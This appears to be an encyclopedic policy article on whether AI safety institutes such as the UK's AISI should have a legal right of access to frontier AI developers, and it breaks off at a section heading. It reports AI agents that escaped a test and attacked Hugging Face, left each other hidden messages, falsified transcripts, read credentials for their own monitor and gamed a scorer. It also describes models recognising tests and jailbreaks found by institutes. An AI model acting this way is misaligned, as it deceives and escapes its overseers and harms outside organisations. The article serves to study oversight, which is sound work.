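# Statutory access for AI safety institutes to frontier AI developers

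## AI safety institutes and what a legal right of access would add

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. It examines whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them, and whether it might deceive or evade the people in charge of it. The two best known are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have access to the newest models because the developers have agreed to provide it. The question of statutory access is whether a law should reinforce or replace that agreement.

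The institutes' names have changed with the politics. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when the British government announced the change. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), critics at the AI Now Institute interpreted this as a turn towards defence and national security. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name the same year, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The American institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), though CAISI remains a more convenient name.

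Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, which changes quickly. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a study from a British defence think tank, lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples of frontier models. By October of the same year, AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A law that listed models by name would be out of date within months, so a statutory definition would have to use criteria that stay relevant as models improve, such as measured capability or the amount of computing used in training.

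### Why governments want to see models before release

In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak gave the simplest reason for an AI safety institute, which was that until then the only people testing the safety of new AI had been "the very companies developing it". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, adds that these companies followed no common standard and that nobody outside could verify their results. Some tests also need secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work, an examiner has to know what works, and ministers argued that only governments can run tests of that kind. They also expected the results to give early warning of the worst risks and to help them write sensible rules later.

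A government can learn a good deal from a model that is already on sale, so none of this strictly requires access before release. The case for earlier access depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company can patch or withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, although some harm may already have happened. But if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone who has downloaded them keeps them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), noted that such open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Testing them can change the outcome only if it happens before release.

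Concern about losing control of AI systems has added to the pressure. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that AISI believes AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though AISI is not certain of this (Associated Press, 2026).

According to AISI's founding paper, evaluations might miss the full extent of what a model can do, and the institute would not certify any system as safe, decide on releases or be a regulator. Those limits still define AISI, and they matter a good deal for what a new law would have to add.

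### From a taskforce to a network

The British government set up its first team for evaluating frontier models in April 2023. Originally called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, it became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, as Markson recounts in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. British access to frontier models goes back to a commitment that Sunak announced in June, in the *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". That wording does not specify how early the access would come or how much of a model the government would see.

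In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The companies had pledged to give the taskforce access, and the UK government wrote only that it would seek the same access for the institute.

The launch coincided with the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met there with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, records an understanding that testers should assess frontier models both before and after deployment. It also divides the work between governments, which later discussion tends to forget. Each government would arrange outside evaluation of models developed in its own country, under its own law, and would plan to share the results with other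 countries where the models would be used, if it could do so safely. The statement did not require companies to hand over models or set a penalty for refusing. AISI has gone beyond this arrangement by testing American models itself rather than waiting for American results.

By the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States, Japan and Singapore had their own institutes and the European Union had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November.

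The network has ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Germany and Italy signed at Seoul but take part only through the EU. Kenya joined without having signed. China, where many of the most important developers outside the United States are based, is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

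The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no powers of its own, so it cannot demand a model from a developer or oblige a member to share one. Its mission statement gives its task as technical alignment on research, testing and guidance. Before the network first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no formal procedure for making decisions and was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. Its output since then fits that description. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is useful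 to testers who already have access to a model, but it does not help others get access.

### What the law could grant

Statutory access is a right set in law to examine a developer's models, records, staff or premises, with a penalty for refusal. A developer grants voluntary access by agreement and can withdraw it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has only voluntary access. Third parties can also interrupt this access, as became clear in September 2026 when the White House reportedly asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI.

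*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by RUSI analysts, also distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for security researchers who use models to defend networks. A statute could provide for any of these, but an institute's right of access concerns what governments may see.

Such a right can be narrow or very broad. The powers below run roughly from lightest to heaviest, each with an invented example.

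1. To request information: an institute orders a developer to send it, within two weeks, the results of the company's own safety tests on a new model.
2. To test a model: the institute's staff spend a month before release trying to get the model to plan a cyberattack.
3. To inspect records and interview staff: after an AI agent escapes from a test environment, examiners read the logs and question the engineers who were on duty.
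4. To enter premises: inspectors arrive at a data centre to check that the training run under way there is the one the company declared.
5. To keep inspectors on site: an examiner works inside the company for a year and follows a model from early training to release.
6. To stop a training run or release: an authority orders the company to hold a model back until it has repaired a dangerous fault.

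Institutes already test some models with developers' consent. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that its staff can see what the underlying model can do. A legal right only to query a model might secure less than developers already give CAISI voluntarily. The statute would have to specify which version the institute gets and in what condition, or a company could comply by supplying its safest version.

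The powers further up the list address a different weakness, which is that an institute that receives only answers and models depends on the developer to choose what to send. Records and interviews let the institute check the company's account against what employees saw and wrote down, and entry lets it check whether the records are complete. An inspector who stays on site doesn't need to know as much in advance about what to ask for. Each step also disrupts the company more and exposes more of its secrets, so a legislature might reasonably grant the first three powers and refuse the rest.

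### Seeing a model and stopping it

The power to stop differs in kind from the others. Access gives a government knowledge but does not by itself let anyone act on it, and a law can grant either power without the other. An institute with complete access but no power to stop might find a grave fault and be able only to advise the company and warn ministers. If a minister had the power to stop but no access, the decision would have to rely on the company's own description of its model.

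The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of ten gaps in the British framework includes the lack of statutory powers for model access (second) separately from the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment (seventh). AISI currently has neither power. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie disputes the view that AISI already protects the public, because it cannot compel a company to engage with it and can only advise if it finds a serious risk.

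Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software, and chose not to release it widely. A commentary in Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, cited this as a case in which no regulator or government could have stopped a wide release. That may not be true of the United States. Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, reported that the Trump administration blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. If so, the US government was able to restrict a release while its own testing institute still depended on developers' agreement.

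A right of access need not turn an institute into a regulator. Parliament could let AISI examine models and leave the decision to halt one with a minister or a separate authority. The institute would remain a technical body, though developers would presumably treat its visits differently once an adverse finding could lead to an order.

### Three meanings of "international" access

Much of the difficulty arises because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and most institutes belong to other countries. "International access" can mean three things, each with a different legal problem.

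A national institute can examine a foreign developer, as AISI does when it tests a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is straightforward when the developer consents. A legal right of access would not be, because the firms behind most of the leading models are outside the United Kingdom's jurisdictional reach, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

It can also mean that several institutes share what one of them has obtained. The Bletchley statement envisaged this for test results, and Adan and colleagues noted that it would inform institutes without models of their own to test about the risks. They also noted that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they expected the results to be shared, and that governments might not want to pass on findings about, say, cyberattacks. A statutory right would weaken the first objection, since the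 company could no longer refuse, but it would not address the second. An institute that receives a report still cannot run its own test unless the model itself is also shared.

Finally, it can mean a body that states create by treaty, with inspectors who answer to all of them. The legal authority would come from the consent of the developer's home state, whose law governs the company directly. No such inspectorate exists for AI, though 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a treaty organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the organisation's purpose as cooperation and global governance and mentions no power to inspect.

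### The main positions

People who want governments to have access to frontier models disagree about which country's laws can bind a developer, how much an inspector can see without putting secrets at risk, and whether an institute could use its access soon enough to make a difference. Their answers lead to five broad positions.

Supporters of voluntary agreements expect developers to share more, and sooner, with testers they trust than with officials who can punish them. Advocates of national law want a legal right of access to models, with penalties for developers that refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* made an early call for such powers the week before the Seoul summit. Others look to the European Union, which already has legal powers to demand information and access from developers that place models on its market. A fourth approach would legally require developers to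 give access to independent evaluators. The government would set the standards and leave most of the testing to the evaluators. Supporters of international inspection think only a body with the consent of the developers' home states, above all the United States and China, could examine every important developer.

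## What institutes would monitor, and what access each task needs

The access an institute needs depends on what it wants to find out. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, institute staff need the model, a practice network and enough time. Finding out whether a company lets that model change its own training code requires the company's records and employees who will answer questions.

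### Levels of access

With black-box access, an examiner can give a model questions or tasks and see what it does, much as a customer can. Public models usually run behind safety filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, but a developer can give the examiner a version with the filters off.

Grey-box access adds some of what happens between the question and the answer. This can include logs of the tools a model used and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. White-box access covers all the weights and code, so an examiner can measure activity inside the model while it works, or retrain it to see which abilities emerge.

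To assess the company itself, and not only its models, an examiner also needs to read documents such as security plans, see logs of who ran which model with what permissions, and talk to staff.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) ranks access on a five-level scale from earlier research. The levels, from lowest to highest, are: querying the model, documents, grey-box access, white-box access and "state-embedded" access. The scale is useful for comparing laws, but it can mislead because a higher level doesn't necessarily include the lower ones. An examiner with the weights may not know who in the company can use the model, and complete company records won't show what happens inside the model when it lies. A law that granted white-box access but not access to records would leave an institute unable to do most of the work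 in the table below.

| Task | Question | Least access that answers it | How often | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing dangerous capabilities | Could the model help someone carry out a serious attack? | Black-box, with filters off and a generous computing budget | Before release and after each major upgrade | What the model could do for someone who got past its filters |
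| Testing safeguards | Do the filters and refusals withstand a determined attacker? | Black-box, to one version with filters on and one with them off | Before release and whenever the filters change | Whether the model itself refuses or only the filter stops it |
| Following training runs | How capable is the next model becoming, and what is training teaching it? | Computing records, training logs and intermediate versions | At the start, then at agreed points in the run | New abilities and bad habits, until training is over |
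| Watching internal deployment | What does the company let its own models do, and who checks them? | Documents, usage logs and interviews | Every 90 days and at each major internal update | Models that never go on sale, and the work they do |
| Checking security and containment | Could someone steal the weights, or could a model escape from a test? | Security records, staff and permission to attack the defences | Yearly and before the riskiest tests | Weak points in systems that the model's answers never mention |
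| Investigating incidents | What happened, why, and could it happen again? | Full logs with written reasoning, staff and the model involved | Within days of a serious incident | Whatever the company leaves out of its own account |

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting an internal model's test scores at least every 90 days. The other intervals are illustrative.

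### Capabilities and safeguards

Black-box access is often enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. It had expected no model released that year to beat the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI told AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) to take administrative control of the company's research systems, but planted no route for them to find.

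OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished but took a median of 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

To find this out, AISI needed versions of the models without the safeguards that customers get, but it did not need the weights. The result may overstate or understate what the models can do. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a success shows only the least that a model can do, and AISI thinks the true capabilities are probably greater. AISI had earlier found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing. A developer could therefore supply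 the right model but make it look weaker than it is by limiting the computing available for tests.

To test safeguards, institutes need the model both with its filters on and with them off, so that they can see how much the filters block. CAISI often gets models with the filters off. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed attacks outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI could easily have missed this if it had tested only the public version, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such behaviour.

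By the end of 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. These times are for one team, and a larger or better-informed team might be quicker.

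Knowing how a system works helps such a team. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and learned its design before testing the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. When its staff combined these with a trick that hijacks the agent, about half of their attempts gave them control of the computer systems the agent was using. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI and Anthropic have both given the two institutes unreleased versions of their filters, and that the institutes found universal jailbreaks, which the companies used to strengthen the filters.

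### Following a training run

An institute that follows a training run needs to know how much computing power the company is using, where it is using it, and what the model can do at intermediate points. Developers save versions of a model during training, so an examiner can test one before training ends. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, AISI ran alignment tests on an early snapshot of the model by agreement. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

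Some tools for monitoring computing use already exist. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded dozens of monitoring measures by readiness. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to stop dangerous AI development, and they call their grades preliminary. They gave the top grade to computing thresholds, periodic inspections of data centres and monitoring of a data centre as a whole. They gave the lowest grade, for measures without a functional prototype, to software that analyses what the chips are working on. So an inspector could probably confirm that a large training run was under way but would need the company's help to find out what the model was being trained to do.

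Even a crude measure of size, such as training compute, would catch some models that release testing misses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release and describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A law that applied only to releases would not have covered the prototype, but one with a training-compute threshold low enough to include models like Sol probably would have.

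Training logs can also show where a habit came from. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent exploited a flaw to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received credit for completing the task. An institute with access only to the finished model might find the habit but would have little chance of finding its cause.

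OpenAI's staff had those logs and the attack still happened, so an outsider with the same logs might also have missed the warning. The argument for outside access at this stage is that a second reader with no deadline to finish the model might have weighed the evidence differently.

### Internal deployment and AI research

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release or without any release. It has become more important because models now do part of the work of building their successors. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), raised the matter on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read passages from the letter to a committee of MPs, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reproduced them. According to those passages, companies are using AI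 to build their next models, and there is evidence that the trend is accelerating.

The letter says it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build better AI without human involvement. But it says that prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). It adds that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

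This is an expert judgement about work that AISI mostly does not see. The companies' records could reduce the uncertainty, since they show how long agents work without supervision and how many of their changes a person reviews. AISI would not find those facts by testing a model shortly before release. The European Union's AI Act may not help much either, as it largely exempts research on models before they reach the market.

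Charnock and colleagues set out what a developer should have to tell. They count as internally deployed any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. They would ask, among other things:

- how the internal model differs from the public ones in areas such as cyberattack
- what share of the company's computing for running models goes to internal ones
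- whether agents typically run without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days
- what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews
- whether the company has tried to make the model fool its own monitors
- how many employees can use the model, and which uses the company prohibits

California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about those models to include. Under their proposal, the public would get summaries, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details through secure channels.

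They take seriously the developers' objections that figures on computing could reveal a company's research strategy, and that news of one company moving a lot of computing into internal AI research could push its rivals to do the same. They argue that normalised figures and confidential reports would deal with most of these concerns, but concede that no such arrangement removes the risk that a regulator will find a company's practices worrying. A company may dislike that prospect, but an institute would have little reason to ask for information that could never cause concern.

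The greater weakness of disclosure is that the company writes the answers. A developer could report in good faith that its monitors catch misbehaving agents and be wrong. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. AISI has also tested frontier companies' internal monitors, with their agreement. A legal right to run such attacks would let an institute check a developer's answers for itself.

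Simulation can fill part of the gap when an institute has no such access. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to engage with some of the work. The results give some reassurance about those models in that setting, but they do not show what permissions models have inside a real company.

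### Security of weights and containment of tests

The security of weights and the containment of tests both depend on a company's computer systems, and a model's answers reveal almost nothing about those systems. During the July tests, OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they all used the same internal store of software packages and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in it. An examiner with a diagram of the test environment might have spotted that weakness, but nobody could have learned of it by querying a model through the public service.

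After escaping, the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them. They also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An institute would therefore want to know whether models can access the systems that monitor them, and to test this by trying to gain access itself.

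Barnett and colleagues gave weight security and broader inspections of a developer's safety and security practices a middle grade for readiness, meaning that either would need significant work before it could be used. Inspectors would also have to show that they could contain their own tests, because AISI found in 2026 that agents in 10 of its 122 runs of one cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

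### Investigating an incident

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outsider can learn from inside a developer, and how far the developer can limit what they learn. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August 2026. The visit was planned to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data.

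METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that by the end, the investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and some 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free model queries to analyse the material.

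The investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. The investigators found that many agents looked for a way to cheat the automatic scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could see the intrusion in its own logs, but working out the motive required access to the agents' messages and reasoning.

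The records were not wholly reliable. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it saw were small tests, and its automated search missed some. An investigator who receives logs from a developer therefore has reason to check whether the company selected them and whether the model altered them.

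OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. METR agreed to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Next Web reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Under its terms, METR could not assess that decision.

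METR also could not query the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators therefore could not rerun the events with one condition changed to see what made the difference. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says it knows of no other redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it was aware the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again.

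LessWrong readers who discussed the report under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators and criticised the terms. One objected that METR had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts. Another proposed a law requiring companies to accept investigation of incidents above a set severity, giving investigators the sort of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

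These criticisms seem fair, but METR still established the sequence of the attack and the agents' motives in under three weeks. A legal right would add most in the areas OpenAI controlled, namely the choice of questions and dates, access to the model, and the published text. METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the root causes of the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

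Investigators also need to know that an incident has occurred. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking the platform. Hugging Face was the first to make the breach public.

A government can be in the same position as Hugging Face. In late September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public, Help Net Security reported. If a developer discovers such a breach and delays warning the government concerned, that government cannot close the gap or check what else the agent reached in the meantime. A right to inspect logs would not help during that time, because the institute would not know which logs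 to ask for. It needs developers to have a duty to report incidents quickly, which is one of Burnham's aims for an agreement between the G20 countries.

### One model from training to release

The following invented example traces one model to show how continuing access differs from testing at release. Several of its events resemble what happened at OpenAI. A company starts training a model called Heron on 11 January 2027 and releases it on 9 August. Under release-only testing, the institute gets the model four weeks before release. If it has continuing access, it can also examine records and intermediate versions and speak to staff throughout.

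| Date in 2027 | What happens | Under release-only testing, an inspector sees | Under continuing access, an inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Training starts | Nothing | The planned computing, the data centre and the security plan for the weights |
| 15 March | An intermediate version overtakes the company's best public model at coding | Nothing | Test results for that version, and the version itself |
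| 3 May | Staff start using Heron to write training code for its successor | Nothing | Heron's permissions, its usage logs and the share of its changes that people review |
| 24 May | A monitor flags agents that get round broken tools by breaking into other systems | Nothing | The alert, the transcripts and the reasons staff give for carrying on |
| 12 July | The company sends the institute a near-final version | Heron for the first time, with filters on and off | The same version, with six months of records to suggest what to test |
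| 9 August | Release | The public version | The public version, and records showing how it differs from the one tested |
| 20 August | A hospital abroad reports a break-in by one of the company's agents | Press reports and the company's statement | Full logs, the agent's reasoning and the staff on duty |
| 9 September | The company says it has fixed the fault | The public version, which seems to behave | The changes to training, and a repeat of the conditions that caused the fault |

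Heron would take 30 weeks to go from the start of training to release, and an institute with release-only access would see nothing of it for the first 26. For the last ten of those 26 weeks, Heron would already be helping to build its successor. The institute might still find in July that Heron breaks into other systems when its tools fail, but only if it thought to test for that. The company would then have just four weeks to retrain the model or postpone the release.

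An institute can have continuing access without keeping someone on site at all times. An embedded assessor, who works on site for a long period, would be well placed to hear about the alert of 24 May. Requiring the developer to forward serious alerts, combined with a few visits, might work nearly as well at much lower cost. Either way, someone at the institute has to read and understand the alert.

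### What behavioural tests cannot establish

Even a thorough behavioural test of Heron in July would leave open whether the model has a hidden aim. Such a test examines what a model does, and Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now ask for assurances that no behavioural test can give. If a model breaks into a network during a test, the examiner learns that it can. But if a model shows no sign of a hidden aim, it may have none, or it may have recognised the test and behaved well until it ended. The test record would be the same in both cases, so an examiner couldn't use it to distinguish them.

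How much this matters depends on how reliably a model with a hidden aim would conceal it. Suppose examiners initially put the chance that a model has a hidden aim at 10%. If such a model would always hide its aim during tests, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%. If it would reveal the aim half the time, a clean result reduces the chance to about 5%, and if it would do so nine times in ten, to about 1%. Behavioural tests therefore provide evidence about hidden aims unless concealment is close to perfect. Examiners do not know how reliable concealment is, and it may well improve as models do.

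There is evidence that models can recognise tests. In April 2026 AISI put an agent inside one of its closed test environments, and the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's precautions. AISI also gave awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September test of Astra, as Help Net Security noted, because a model that suspects a simulation might behave differently outside it. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody real will suffer.

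The dispute over Astra's alignment shows the problem in practice. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on LessWrong, Sol complied 52% of the time and Astra never did on a test in which other agents on a message board gave improper instructions. In more realistic work settings, Astra did only two to three times better. The essay interprets this as a sign that OpenAI had trained away particular faults without changing their underlying cause. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on METR's investigation, made a similar criticism, quoted in Transformer. This explanation is plausible, but training could also have produced a real improvement that is largest in the situations it covered. The critics found the discrepancy by comparing behavioural results across settings, so an institute with a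 wide range of realistic tests could find others like it.

Grey-box access helps because models often write down their plans. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents falsified records of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and METR learned most about their motives from that reasoning. Examiners cannot count on a model's reasoning remaining this informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says its results make it important to develop ways of auditing alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the findings came largely from tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, and that OpenAI found no evidence of Astra hiding messages in its reasoning.

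Examiners can use white-box methods to look for the same things inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test that they train on a model's internal activity to tell, for example, honest answers from deceptive ones. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which such probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those results are good, but they came from scenarios where the researchers knew which answers were deceptive. Deception might be rare in ordinary use. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, an equally accurate probe would raise about ten false alarms for each real case. Seth and Sankarapu think these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

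Seth and Sankarapu may also overstate what the law requires. SB 53, for instance, requires a developer to assess and manage catastrophic risk, but not to prove that a model has no hidden aims. They accept that a company can meet the letter of such laws with documents and its own assurances, but they worry that officials will treat a clean test report as stronger evidence than it is. They want laws to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and they want examiners to get access to models' internal activity. They would seek that access by extending developers' existing voluntary agreements, and do not ask for a near-term legal mandate.

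## The case for voluntary access, and how it has held up

Supporters of voluntary access think a test works best when the developer wants it to succeed. British ministers, the US administration and the developers have each had reasons to prefer agreements to a statutory right. Voluntary agreements have produced useful tests and early warnings, but they did not give AISI access to some of the newest American models in September 2026.

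### Why governments and developers prefer agreement

An agreement can take effect as soon as both sides accept it. About two months after the British government set up the taskforce that preceded AISI, three leading developers had promised the taskforce access. A bill would almost certainly have taken longer, and its drafters would have had to define a frontier model before the government had much experience testing one.

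Ministers then told MPs that Britain did not need an AI-specific law, and that improving the technology's safety and regulators' skills mattered more, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. But in February 2024 the same government said it would consider binding requirements for the companies developing the most powerful systems, since voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". The original British case was therefore largely about timing, as ministers wanted to understand the models before regulating them and did not claim that voluntary agreements would always be enough.

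A willing developer may also provide things that a statute does not name, because its drafters cannot foresee everything that an institute will find useful. Suppose a law entitles an institute to "the model and its safety documentation". The institute's testers notice that a filter blocks a dangerous question but lets it through when they split it across several messages. To find out why, they want to see the examples that the company used to train the filter and talk to the engineer who built it. Under a voluntary agreement they can call the engineer, but if they rely on the statute, the company's lawyers might reply that a filter's training examples are not safety documentation.

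Some of AISI's current access would be hard to write into law in advance. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its staff test models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. AISI's new research memorandum with Google DeepMind also extends an existing partnership beyond testing.

This argument assumes that developers would become less helpful if the institute could also compel them. They might, but nobody has tested this on AISI or CAISI, because neither has ever had that power. A company might equally keep answering informal questions because it knew a formal demand could follow.

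Supporters also argue that voluntary access helps AISI recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has brought leading technical specialists into government even though it pays less than the private sector. The chance to work on unreleased models is presumably part of the attraction. A legal right of access would offer the same chance if it worked, so the recruitment argument is mainly a case against turning AISI into an inspectorate whose staff spend their time on compliance paperwork.

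For Britain, the most persuasive argument is that voluntary agreements have given it access it could not have compelled. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to a transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another exchange that Westminster Brief transcribed, a minister called AISI one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

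Developers get their models tested by people who may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that company staff do not. They can fix a flaw before customers or attackers find it, and they keep control of what leaves the company. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that OpenAI sees some value in the tests.

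### What the agreements have produced

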